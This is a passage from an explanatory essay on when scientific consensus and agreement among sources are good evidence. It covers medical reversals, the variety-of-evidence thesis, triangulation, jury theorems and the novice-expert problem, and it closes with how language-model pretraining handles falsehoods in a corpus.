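In every case, the decisive evidence avoided whatever had caused the earlier sources to share an error. Random assignment meant that a woman's health no longer influenced whether she took hormones. Chemical tests did not depend on Dawson's account of where the bones came from. Fairly small amounts of evidence could therefore outweigh much larger ones. The 265 cells counted for more than 40 earlier studies because those studies had repeated a judgement that nobody could make reliably from the old images.

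Sometimes people already had better evidence, without a new instrument, but overlooked it. Painter had seen 46 chromosomes in his clearest cells, and pathologists had seen the stomach bacteria for a century. Like the analysts who saw the wall in the satellite photographs, they explained away what did not fit the accepted view.

Dissent alone did not overturn any of these errors. Scientists were right to want more than a colleague's disagreement, because almost every consensus, sound or not, has dissenters. The withdrawal of the peanut advice in 2009 comes closest to an exception, but although experts dropped the advice without a trial, they did so because they could find no evidence for it. Dissenters helped by raising questions that researchers could test. Doubts about whether the Piltdown jaw belonged with the skull gave Oakley a question he could answer by measurement, and the puzzle of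 the Israeli children led directly to LEAP.

Most biologists learned that humans have 46 chromosomes from a journal article, which is also testimony. But Tjio and Levan had described their method in enough detail for others to repeat it, and Ford and Hamerton confirmed the result in a different tissue within the year.

### How often is a consensus wrong?

These five cases cannot show how often scientists agree on something false. People remember consensuses that collapsed and seldom write about those that survived every test, which makes consensus look less reliable than it is. Undiscovered errors have the opposite effect because they are missing from the record.

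Medicine is one of the better fields for estimating how often a consensus is overturned, because researchers regularly run trials of treatments that doctors already use. When such a trial finds that an established practice doesn't work, researchers call the result a medical reversal. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) identified 396 reversals in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*.

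To calculate a reversal rate, we need to know how many established practices were tested. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* provides this for cancer medicine. It covers all 1,542 randomised trials that leading oncology journals published from 2009 to 2018. Of these, 495 tested established practices, and 68 of those had negative results. Excluding four that systematic reviews had contradicted left 64 reversals, or 13% of the trials of established practices. Systematic reviews confirmed only 20 of the 64, or 4% of the 495 trials. For most of the rest, nobody had yet combined the evidence.

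The 13% and 4% figures don't measure the share of medical consensuses that are wrong. They may be too high, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt and because a small trial can miss a real benefit. They also leave out practices that nobody tests, and there is no good way to estimate how many of those are mistaken. Most experts may also never have agreed on some treatments in common use.

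The hormone therapy case is not typical of observational studies. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* reports that systematic reviews usually find good agreement between observational studies and randomised trials of the same treatment, though less agreement on the size of the effect. In one comparison, 62% of the observational and randomised studies on the same topic had odds ratios, a measure of effect size, that differed by more than half.

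## Does variety of evidence protect better than quantity?

One randomised trial of hormone therapy outweighed more than 40 observational studies because it did not share their bias. Many philosophers of science generalise from such cases to the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. Their favourite example is the French physicist Jean Perrin's argument that molecules exist.

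### Thirteen ways to count molecules

In the nineteenth century, some leading chemists and physicists regarded molecules as a convenient fiction, since nobody could see one. If molecules exist, 18 grams of water and 2 grams of hydrogen (one mole of each) contain the same number of them, Avogadro's number, N, which is about 6.022 × 10^23. Perrin described thirteen ways to determine N. According to *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, three came from his own experiments on Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny grains in a liquid.

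In one experiment he counted the grains at different heights in water. Gravity pulls the grains down, while collisions with water molecules keep knocking them about, so they thin out with height as air does on a mountain:

(number of grains at height h) / (number at the bottom) = exp(−Nwh / RT)

Here w is the weight of a grain in water, T is the temperature and R is a constant known from experiments on gases. Perrin could measure everything except N, so he could solve for it. In the other two experiments he measured how far the grains drifted and how much they turned in a given time, both of which also depend on N.

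Other methods did not involve grains. Radium gives off alpha particles, each of which becomes a helium atom, so physicists could count the particles, measure the helium that collected and calculate how many atoms make up a mole. Another method used the blue of the sky, because the amount of sunlight that air scatters depends on how many molecules it contains.

The methods gave answers of similar size. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this would be an astonishing coincidence if there were no molecules. Suppose that, without molecules, each method could have given an answer anywhere within ten powers of ten, with equal probability. The other twelve would then have had a one-in-a-trillion chance of all landing in the same power of ten as the first. The range is arbitrary, but any reasonable choice makes the coincidence very unlikely.

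*Jean Perrin and the philosophers' stories* (2020) calls this an exceptionally strong argument and notes that it also supported the assumptions behind each method. For example, Perrin had to assume that the usual formula for drag on a sphere applied to microscopic grains. If it hadn't, his results should have disagreed with those from radium.

The thirteen methods were not fully independent, however, because all three of Perrin's own experiments required the radius of the grains. If he had overestimated the radius by 5%, the height experiment would have given a value of N about 14% too low, and the drift experiment a value about 5% too low. The radium method did not use grains, so its agreement with Perrin's experiments was stronger evidence than their agreement with one another.

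Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, argues that the usual story of Perrin's work distorts both the work and its significance. On his reading, Perrin grounded the molecular theory empirically by showing how to measure one of its quantities consistently, but did not prove that molecules are real. Each calculation did assume the molecular theory. But anyone who rejected molecules still had to explain why such different experiments gave similar numbers, and nobody had a good alternative explanation.

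### Two readings or two instruments

A simple example shows why a second instrument can be worth more than a second reading. Suppose that an instrument has a 10% chance of being stuck, in which case it always reports "positive". Otherwise it is right 90% of the time, whether the claim it tests is true or false. The probabilities of two positives from the same instrument are:

- If the claim is true: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.829
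- If the claim is false: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109

A single positive has a probability of 0.91 if the claim is true and 0.19 if it is false, for a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. Two positives from the same instrument have a ratio of 0.829/0.109, or about 7.6. If two instruments fail independently, we can multiply their ratios, so one positive from each gives about 23.

| Positive results | All from one instrument | Each from a separate instrument |
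|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 23 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 110 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 6 million |

With one instrument, the ratio falls after the second positive, and ten positives are weaker evidence than one. This happens for the same reason that a long run of positives made the Roman pot look contaminated.

The last column assumes that nothing could make all the instruments stick at the same time. If there is a 1% chance of that, the ratio for five instruments drops from about 2,500 to about 61, because the possibility of a shared failure limits the ratio for a group of instruments just as it does for a consensus. Using five methods that work in different ways may greatly reduce that chance, while buying five instruments of the same model does little to reduce it.

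### When more of the same is better

*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) shows that the variety-of-evidence thesis is not always true. In its model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which reports "positive" with a fixed probability regardless of the truth. For example, an instrument might have a 20% chance of being reliable, and a randomiser might report "positive" 20% of the time.

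If both positives come from one instrument, their probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.232, when the claim is true and 0.032 when it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 7.25. If they come from two independent instruments, the ratio is (0.36/0.16)², or about 5.1. A randomiser would rarely report "positive" twice, so a repeated positive suggests that the instrument is reliable, and this raises the weight of both results. One positive from each of two instruments is weaker evidence that either is reliable.

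In this model, two positives from one instrument are stronger evidence than one positive from each of two instruments if and only if a single test of a true claim would come back negative more than half the time. Here it would do so 64% of the time.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compared repeating a test with an instrument that may be unreliable to testing several consequences of the hypothesis, calibrating the instrument, and finding theoretical reasons to trust it. Calibration tests the instrument on something whose answer the scientist already knows, much like checking a source against verified facts.

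*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) replaced the randomiser with a source whose fixed bias makes it always give the same answer. With the same numbers, 20% of sources are reliable and 20% of the rest always say "positive". One positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and further positives from the same source don't change it. Positives from two independent sources have a combined ratio of about 5.1, so varied evidence is again stronger than repeated evidence.

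This fits testimony better than the randomiser does. When an instrument reports at random, its earlier reports don't affect its later ones, but a witness who guessed on Monday will remember her guess on Tuesday, so asking her again tells us almost nothing.

Claveau also found that the thesis needs qualifying when sources are partly independent. Suppose two instruments from one factory either both work or are both broken, but if broken, each sticks on "positive" or "negative" independently of the other. With the same numbers, one positive from each gives a likelihood ratio of 7.25, compared with 5.1 for fully independent instruments. Two broken instruments would seldom both stick on "positive", so two positives suggest that both instruments work. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, a later paper, reports exceptions however likely the sources are to be unreliable.

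These models treat reliable sources as perfect and unreliable ones as useless. Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, allowed good instruments to make random errors and biased ones to give either result. They still found exceptions to the thesis, but in a smaller range of cases, and it held in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased. Whether it holds depends on how many false positives each kind of instrument produces for every true one.

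For a rough illustration, suppose that half of all instruments are sound and right 90% of the time. The rest are faulty and report "positive" at a fixed rate, whatever the truth. The likelihood ratios for two positives are:

| How often a faulty instrument reports "positive" | Both from one instrument | One from each of two instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 | 13 |
| 30% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 5.4 |
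| 90% | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Shared errors in testimony belong near the bottom of this table. People who have learned the same misconception will nearly always affirm it, and a propagandist's outlets will affirm whatever the propagandist wants. The exceptions mostly involve sources that would rarely have made the claim by mistake.

### Models that share assumptions

Scientists also look for variety among theoretical models. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that every model of a population leaves out or distorts something, so biologists should build several that simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if the models still lead to the same conclusion, it probably does not depend on any one simplification.

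The philosopher William Wimsatt extended this idea to measurements, experiments and perception. He called a result robust if several independent methods lead to it, and warned that methods can look independent when they are not. One of his examples was group selection, in which evolution favours traits that help groups compete with other groups. In most mathematical models, it was too weak to matter. The biologist Michael Wade examined these models and found that they shared assumptions that weakened group selection, such as that migrants from all groups mix in a single pool before founding new ones.

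Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober turned this worry into a general objection in 1993. If we know at least one of the models is accurate, a conclusion they all share must be true. But scientists rarely know this, and if all the models are false, their agreement may come from something false they have in common, as with the raters and their textbook.

Levins replied that the models should share a core of assumptions that biologists have good reason to believe. Varying the doubtful assumptions around this core shows that the conclusion does not depend on them. This is a fair answer, but the conclusion is then only as secure as the core, which biologists cannot test with the models alone. Lehtinen similarly argues that agreement among models confirms a conclusion indirectly. Once scientists know that the conclusion follows from the core, observations that support the core also support the conclusion,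 though not necessarily enough to make it probable.

### Variety against a particular rival

These disputes leave open which differences between pieces of evidence matter. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that statistical independence fails to capture the kind of variety scientists look for. If everyone is certain that a tape measure is accurate, repeated readings from it can be conditionally independent, yet nobody would call them varied.

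In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that a new test adds useful variety if the hypothesis predicts the same result as before and a rival explanation predicts a different one. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen grains jittering in water, one explanation was that they were alive. He ruled this out by testing powdered glass and rock, which also jittered. Testing a hundred more kinds of pollen would have added evidence but would not have ruled it out.

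This account clarifies what went wrong with Piltdown man. The second find was varied evidence against an accidental mixture of bones, but it only repeated the first find as evidence against forgery, because a forger could easily plant bones at two sites.

An inquirer can therefore ask which explanation of the earlier agreement each new source could have contradicted. This works only for explanations she has thought of, although a very different method may happen to rule out others. The account may also fit experiments better than models. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the account's limits when scientists apply it to agreement among models.

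### When different methods disagree

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objects that arguments from variety help only when the varied evidence agrees, which it often does not. One of his examples is influenza, where different kinds of studies gave conflicting answers about whether the virus spreads mainly through the air or by contact. Scientists have no generally accepted method for combining different kinds of evidence, so people who weigh the same studies differently can reach opposite conclusions.

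Combining conflicting results is easy if we know how each source fails. Suppose two separate instruments of the kind that may be stuck on "positive" disagree about a claim. The probability of this particular pair of results is 0.91 × 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.19 × 0.81 if it is false, so the evidence is nearly 2 to 1 against the claim. The negative counts for more because a stuck instrument could not have produced it. Stegenga's objection has force because scientists usually don't know these probabilities, and may judge a method partly by whether they like its results.

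Disagreement is still useful as a warning, as it was with the two values for the neutron's lifetime.

### Triangulation

Epidemiologists have developed a more systematic way to use differences between methods, called triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as combining results from several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. The approaches must address the same causal question. Researchers should also account for when and for how long people were exposed to the suspected cause, state each approach's main biases and, where possible, predict the direction of each bias.

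Ideally, some of the biases run in opposite directions. If one method overestimates an effect by a and another underestimates it by b, their results differ by a + b, ignoring random error, so they agree only if both biases are zero. Two methods that err in the same direction can agree however large their errors are.

Lawlor and colleagues stress that applying several statistical techniques to one dataset is not triangulation. Each technique may adjust for wealth differently, but if the dataset records wealth badly, they will all leave the same bias. *Triangulation in biomedical research* gives the example of an outcome misclassified in the data, which could bias several methods in the same direction.

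Even very different study designs can share a flaw. Researchers can estimate the effect of LDL cholesterol on heart disease from trials of statins, drugs that lower it, or by comparing people who inherited different gene variants. The second method, called Mendelian randomisation, works somewhat like a trial because parents pass variants on at random. But some variants act on the same biological pathway as statins. If that pathway also affects the heart through other fats in the blood, both estimates of LDL cholesterol's effect will wrongly include the effect of those fats.

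Studies of breastfeeding give a numerical example of triangulation. In Britain, breastfed children tend to be thinner and score higher on intelligence tests, but their parents also tend to be better off. *What are the causal effects of breastfeeding* (Brion, Lawlor and colleagues, 2011) compared British children with children from Pelotas in Brazil. In the British group, the odds that a mother was still breastfeeding at three months were about 13 times as high at the top of the education scale as at the bottom. In Pelotas they were about 1.5 times as high, a difference that could have been due to chance.

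They also used a trial in Belarus that randomly assigned some mothers to a programme encouraging breastfeeding. The cohort columns show the difference for each step up in breastfeeding duration, from under one month to six months or more, after adjustment for family income, education and social class. The trial column shows the difference between the two groups of children, so its figures are on a different scale. 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

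| Outcome | British cohort | Brazilian cohort | Belarus trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | −0.16 (−0.22 to −0.09) | 0.14 (−0.07 to 0.36) | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.3) |
| IQ | 0.97 (0.62 to 1.32) | 1.97 (0.88 to 3.05) | 5.9 (−1.0 to 12.8) |

Better-off children were thinner in Britain but heavier in Pelotas, Brazil. Leftover effects of wealth would therefore make breastfeeding look protective in Britain and, if anything, harmful in Pelotas. The results for body mass index follow this pattern, and the trial of a breastfeeding programme found no reduction in the index. Children in the programme still weren't thinner at eleven and a half, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Breastfeeding does not protect against childhood obesity*.

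Lawlor and colleagues also checked whether breastfeeding was associated with parents' reports of pigeons getting into the home, which it could not plausibly affect. Breastfed children were less likely to be obese, and their parents were less likely to report pigeons, by about the same amount. The association with pigeons must come from other differences between families, and the same differences probably explain the association with obesity.

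The evidence on IQ is less conclusive. Brion and colleagues concluded that breastfeeding may raise IQ, since the association also appeared in Brazil, where wealth had little to do with who breastfed. But the trial's interval includes zero. In Britain, adjusting for family circumstances reduced the IQ advantage of children breastfed for at least six months from 8.4 points to 2.9, and errors in measuring those circumstances might explain some of the rest. All the mothers in the trial had started breastfeeding, so it tested the effect of encouraging them to breastfeed longer and more exclusively, and did not compare breastfeeding with formula.

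Triangulation can also leave researchers too much room to explain disagreements away. Lawlor and colleagues compared estimates from observational studies, drug trials and genetic variants of how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. They expected bias to exaggerate the benefit in the first two, but the genetic estimate was the largest. They attributed this to the gene variants having affected blood pressure for an average of about 55 years, compared with 13 years in the observational studies and under 5 in the trials. This is plausible, and the benefit increases with duration across the three approaches, but an explanation chosen after seeing the results is weaker evidence than a prediction.

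Planning makes it harder to choose a convenient explanation afterwards. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends selecting complementary approaches before conducting them. If researchers have already written down which way they expect each method to err, the results can contradict their predictions.

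## When is agreement among experts good evidence?

Few people can carry out a triangulation study themselves. To find out whether a drug works or what is warming the climate, they usually have to rely on researchers and on how many of them agree. An eighteenth-century theorem seems to justify counting how many agree.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Jury theorems are mathematical results about how well groups make correct decisions (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2021, *Jury Theorems*). In the original version, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, voters choose between two answers by majority. One answer is correct, the voters are conditionally independent, and each has the same probability p, above one half, of choosing the correct answer.

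Suppose p is 0.6. Three voters are all right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of voters n, we add up the probabilities of every result in which more than half are right:

probability that the majority is right = sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

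C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. For 101 voters the sum comes to about 98%. We would expect about 61 of them to be right, give or take five, so a wrong majority would be unusual. As the group grows, its majority becomes more reliable and eventually almost certain to be right. But if a misconception reduced every voter's accuracy to 40%, a majority of 101 would be right only 2% of the time.

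Experts in one field read the same journals and use the same data, so their errors are rarely independent. Ladha (1992) proved that a majority can still do better than a single voter if the votes are not too strongly correlated. Dietrich and List (2004) modelled jurors who all see the same evidence and whose votes depend on the truth only through that evidence. In this model, a very large jury will reliably follow the evidence, so its accuracy cannot exceed the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

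For example, suppose the evidence points to the correct answer 80% of the time, and each expert reads it correctly two times out of three. Each expert is then right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60%, the same as Condorcet's voters above.

| Number of experts | Majority right, if the experts are independent | Majority right, if they share the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
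| 11 | 75% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | 80% |

The two kinds of group are hard to tell apart when they are small. Adding experts who share the same evidence corrects individual misreadings at first, but by 101 experts there is almost nothing left to correct, and only better evidence can help. More epidemiologists reading the same observational studies of hormone therapy would not have discovered that the apparent benefit would disappear with better evidence.

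Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) proved a theorem with more realistic assumptions, under which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. They argue that this restores the importance of education and deliberation, which seem unnecessary if any large crowd is bound to be right. In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, they add that Condorcet's assumptions of independence and competence are hard to satisfy together. To make experts' errors independent, a theorist has to hold fixed whatever influences them all, such as a dataset. But if the dataset is misleading, each expert who relies on it is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the competence assumption.

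### How a novice can judge experts

When experts disagree, a layperson often cannot follow the dispute. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether she can nevertheless have good reasons to trust one expert over another. This is the novice–expert problem. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that such trust must be blind. Goldman replies that a novice may lack an expert's reasons for a claim and still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. He lists five sources of evidence she could use:

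- The experts' arguments. She may be unable to judge their premises, but she can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. This is a weak sign, because a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than she is.
- Agreement from other experts.
- Assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and professional accreditation. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners themselves believe.
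- The experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, so bias need not explain the whole difference.
- The experts' track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five, though they seem to require the novice to know the right answers already. He points out that a question she can't answer at one time may be easy to answer at another. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe in a hundred years, but anybody there on the day can see whether it happens. A successful prediction is also evidence of expertise that doesn't depend on colleagues' opinions of the expert. But many disputed questions don't produce predictions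 that a layperson can check before she has to decide.

Goldman presents these as possible answers and does not claim that a novice will always have enough evidence. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* explains that the problem matters beyond philosophy because citizens have to choose between policies that depend on research they cannot assess. It argues that relying on testimony is compatible with democracy. The less hopeful *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem.

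### Followers, vetters and checkers

Goldman's objection to simply counting experts starts with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Call the guru X and a follower Y. The likelihood ratio of their agreement on a claim is:

(probability that X believes it if it is true / probability that X believes it if it is false) × (probability that Y agrees with X if it is true / probability that Y agrees with X if it is false)

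For a blind follower the second factor is 1, so his agreement adds no evidence, just as the nine people who repeated one witness added none. Goldman shows that the same holds for a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Y's agreement adds evidence for the claim only if Y would have been less likely to agree had the guru been mistaken.

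Agreement can therefore be good evidence even when the experts are not fully independent. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett describes a student who copies a classmate's exam answer but has a 50% chance of noticing a mistake. If the classmate is right 90% of the time, the odds on her answer are 9 to 1. If the copier never changes a correct answer, he is twice as likely to agree when the answer is right as when it is wrong, so his agreement raises the odds to 18 to 1, or about 95%. If he had instead worked alone and was also right 90% of the time, his agreement would raise them to 81 to 1, or about 99%.

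A small group of experts who check claims for themselves can outweigh a larger group who do not. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of relying on how many experts agree. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his example of people who accept whatever a certain meteorologist forecasts. These people may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If so, their trust is evidence that she is reliable.

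Suppose a novice thinks rain is as likely as not, and that a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). If the forecaster predicts rain, the novice should put the chance of rain at 70%. If someone who knows her record and would follow only a good forecaster then repeats the forecast, the chance rises to 90%. A thousand more people who know the same record cannot raise it further, because even a good forecaster is right only 90% of the time.

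Coady's example is a weaker objection to Goldman than it seems. A wrong forecast is more likely than a right one to come from a useless forecaster, whom a good judge would not have followed. The judge is therefore more likely to agree with a forecast when it is right, which is all that Goldman's formula requires.

Jennifer Lackey (2013) makes a similar objection. She distinguishes experts who merely repeat a colleague's view from those who first assess the colleague's reliability and look out for contrary evidence. An expert who merely repeats the view adds nothing, but Lackey argues that he is also too irrational to count as the colleague's equal. His case therefore can't show that agreement among competent experts is worthless when it depends on a single source.

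Barnett answers with a case in which everybody is competent and nobody copies. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by their strut, and one woman, Dawn, by their head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions are all repeating the result of one method, however carefully each of them chose it.

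Barnett concludes that an additional opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already had. Vetting a source therefore matters only while the outcome is in doubt. For example, a student's decision to copy a classmate gives us new evidence if we did not know whether he would judge her reliable, but not if we already knew he trusted her.

However, unpredictable agreement can be worthless too. Barnett imagines a student who rolls a die and copies his classmate's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He agrees with her five times out of six whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement is no evidence that she is right. Goldman's formula gives this result directly, since the second factor is again 1.

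Coady and Lackey are right that deference can be evidence, but it is evidence about the person the other experts defer to. A novice can justifiably be more confident than that person's reliability warrants only if the other experts have some access to the truth that doesn't depend on that person.

Even experts who start with such access may stop using it. Coady discusses information cascades, which economists use to explain how sensible people can end up following one another. Suppose that people take turns choosing between two answers. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and can see earlier choices but not earlier clues. If the first two people choose the same answer, the third should choose it too, even if her clue points the other way, and so should everyone after her. If people toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced, the group settles on the right answer only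 about 75% of the time, however large it gets. If a thousand people answered without seeing one another's choices, the majority would almost certainly be right.

### Agreement through citation

Scientists see one another's conclusions through citations. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how citations spread one belief about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Many papers stated that patients' muscles produce beta-amyloid, a protein that also accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the muscles.

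Greenberg assembled 242 papers that addressed this belief and mapped the 675 citations between them that concerned it. He counted 220,553 citation paths supporting the belief, where a path is a chain of papers in which each cites the next.

Citation paths to a claim can multiply faster than the evidence for it. Suppose one paper reports an experiment, and 19 later papers add no evidence but each cite all the papers before them. There are 190 citations, but 262,144 paths lead from the last paper back to the first. A reader who follows the references will keep finding support, all of it from the same experiment.

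Greenberg identified three ways in which the belief gained authority that the data did not justify:

- Authors mostly cited the experiments that supported it and neglected those that weakened or contradicted it.
- Review articles and other papers without any data on the question repeated it, which greatly increased the number of papers that seemed to back it.
- Some authors cited a paper as having established what it had only proposed, so a hypothesis became a fact through citation alone.

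He found the same patterns in grant applications funded by the US National Institutes of Health, where applicants sometimes used the belief to justify their requests.

The study covers one belief about one disease, so it cannot show how common such distortions are. Greenberg worked on the disease himself and had to judge which papers supported the belief, and someone with different views might have judged differently. He also did not show that the belief was false. But a novice who counted papers would have greatly overestimated the evidence for it. She would have done better to count the experiments, including those nobody cited.

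### Tests of a consensus

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller asks when knowledge is the best explanation of an agreement. Experts might instead agree because of a shared bias, a shared interest or pressure from colleagues. Miller proposes three conditions:

- The experts appear to have several different lines of evidence that support the same conclusion.
- They come from varied social backgrounds, so a common interest or prejudice is less likely to explain their agreement.
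- They share standards of evidence and use their terms in the same way. Otherwise they may seem to agree while meaning different things.

The first two conditions protect against different errors. Social diversity does nothing to correct a faulty technique that laboratories in many countries share, such as the one behind the long-accepted count of 48 human chromosomes. Varied evidence offers less protection if everyone involved profits from the same conclusion, because they may all interpret the evidence to support it. The third condition also has a drawback, since shared standards may be wrong.

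The historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that scientific claims deserve trust when a community has seriously scrutinized them, and that a diverse community is better at noticing assumptions its members would otherwise take for granted. On this view, a consensus is better evidence if dissenters had a real chance to overturn it. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Ep 26*, she also argues for accepting more than one kind of scientific method. A Reuters Institute paper for journalists (2026) likewise calls for social and disciplinary diversity, and for adversarial exchanges instead of "quiet consensus".

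Peter Vickers's *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) comes closer than Miller or Oreskes to a rule that a novice could apply quickly. Vickers proposes that we can treat a claim as established for good if at least 95% of the relevant experts would state it as a fact without hedging, provided that the scientific community is large, international and diverse. A novice could check most of this from a survey without understanding the science.

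The chromosome count is a difficult case for Vickers's rule, because biologists in several countries taught the wrong number for three decades. Vickers could reply that few of them had counted chromosomes themselves, but then a novice would need to know which experts are relevant, and she can't learn that from a survey. The rule's error rate is also unknown, and showing that it is low would require checking hundreds of such consensuses by independent means.

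### The consensus on climate change

The claim that humans are warming the climate clearly meets Vickers's numerical threshold. Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) defend their analysis of 1,372 climate researchers in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*. They had found that 97–98% of those who published most actively accepted the main conclusions about human-caused warming, according to the abstract quoted by Decision Science News. The Oxford Uehiro Centre notes that other studies also found about 97% agreement. Lynas and colleagues (2021) put agreement in the peer-reviewed literature above 99%.

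Anderegg and colleagues also reported that the unconvinced researchers had less expertise and prominence, but they measured these by publications and citations, which can reflect a field's preferences as well as the quality of its work. Counting papers can also overstate the evidence. A biologist who studies how warming affects butterflies will usually rely on climate scientists for its cause, so her paper isn't independent evidence of that cause. The most informative agreement is among researchers who investigate what is causing the warming.

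Their evidence is varied in the way Miller requires, and different parts of it count against different rival explanations:

- Laboratory measurements since the nineteenth century show that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, the form in which the Earth loses heat.
- The amount of oxygen in the air has fallen as carbon dioxide has risen. We would expect this if the extra carbon dioxide came from burning fuel, but not if it came from volcanoes or the oceans.
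- The lower atmosphere has warmed while the upper stratosphere has cooled. A brighter sun would have warmed both. Ozone loss accounts for some of the cooling, but not all of it.

The third observation is also part of the field's track record. In 1967 the climate scientists Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the surface and cool the stratosphere, well before satellites could measure the change.

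Some of the people who checked the evidence were also ready to disagree. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the existing analyses of land temperatures and set up Berkeley Earth to redo them. Its funders included a foundation of Charles Koch, whose company refines oil. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and that humans had caused almost all of it. His team used many of the same thermometer readings as earlier groups, so it might not have found an error in the readings themselves. But it could have exposed a faulty analysis, and Muller would have had good reason to publish that finding.

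Government representatives, including delegates from oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia, approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. The 2021 summary calls it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Critics sometimes suggest that climate scientists agree because alarming results attract funding. This motive might affect researchers, but it does not explain why governments with the opposite interest have accepted the conclusion.

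Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues surveyed 3,367 people, including climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists and non-experts. Climate experts saw less disagreement about climate change within their field than educated non-experts did, and thought personal and institutional biases played a smaller part in it. They know the field better, but they are judging themselves, so their view of their own biases deserves less weight than their report of how much their colleagues disagree.

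Agreement is weaker evidence for precise estimates of future warming. Many climate models share computer code and assumptions about clouds, so their agreement on a figure counts for less than agreement among the same number of independent models would.

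## What does a language model learn from a corpus full of falsehoods?

A language model learns to predict text during pretraining, with no way to ask experts how they reached a consensus, as a novice could when deciding whether to trust it. Whether pretraining favours true claims over false ones depends largely on the kind of errors in the text.

### Predicting what people write

Suppose that 70% of the pages that answer a certain question give the same false answer, 30% give the true one, and nothing else on a page shows which answer to expect. For each page, the model pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that appears. If it gives the false answer probability q, then:

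average penalty = −0.7 × log(q) − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that was 99% sure of the true answer would have a penalty of about 3.2, so further training would move it away from that answer and towards the proportions in the text.

A model could still end up giving true answers for two reasons. If the 70% of pages that are mistaken are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about 7%, and the true answer is the most common at 30%. A model that gives its most probable answer will then be right, even though it has no preference for truth. True answers may also take less space to store. One rule gives the right answer to every multiplication problem, but random mistakes follow no rule, so a model would have to memorise each one. A model with limited capacity might therefore come to favour the true answers.

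Neither advantage helps against a shared error, because everyone who makes it gives the same wrong answer.

### Correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested the storage idea by training small models from scratch. It is a single-author preprint, and its models are far smaller than commercial ones.

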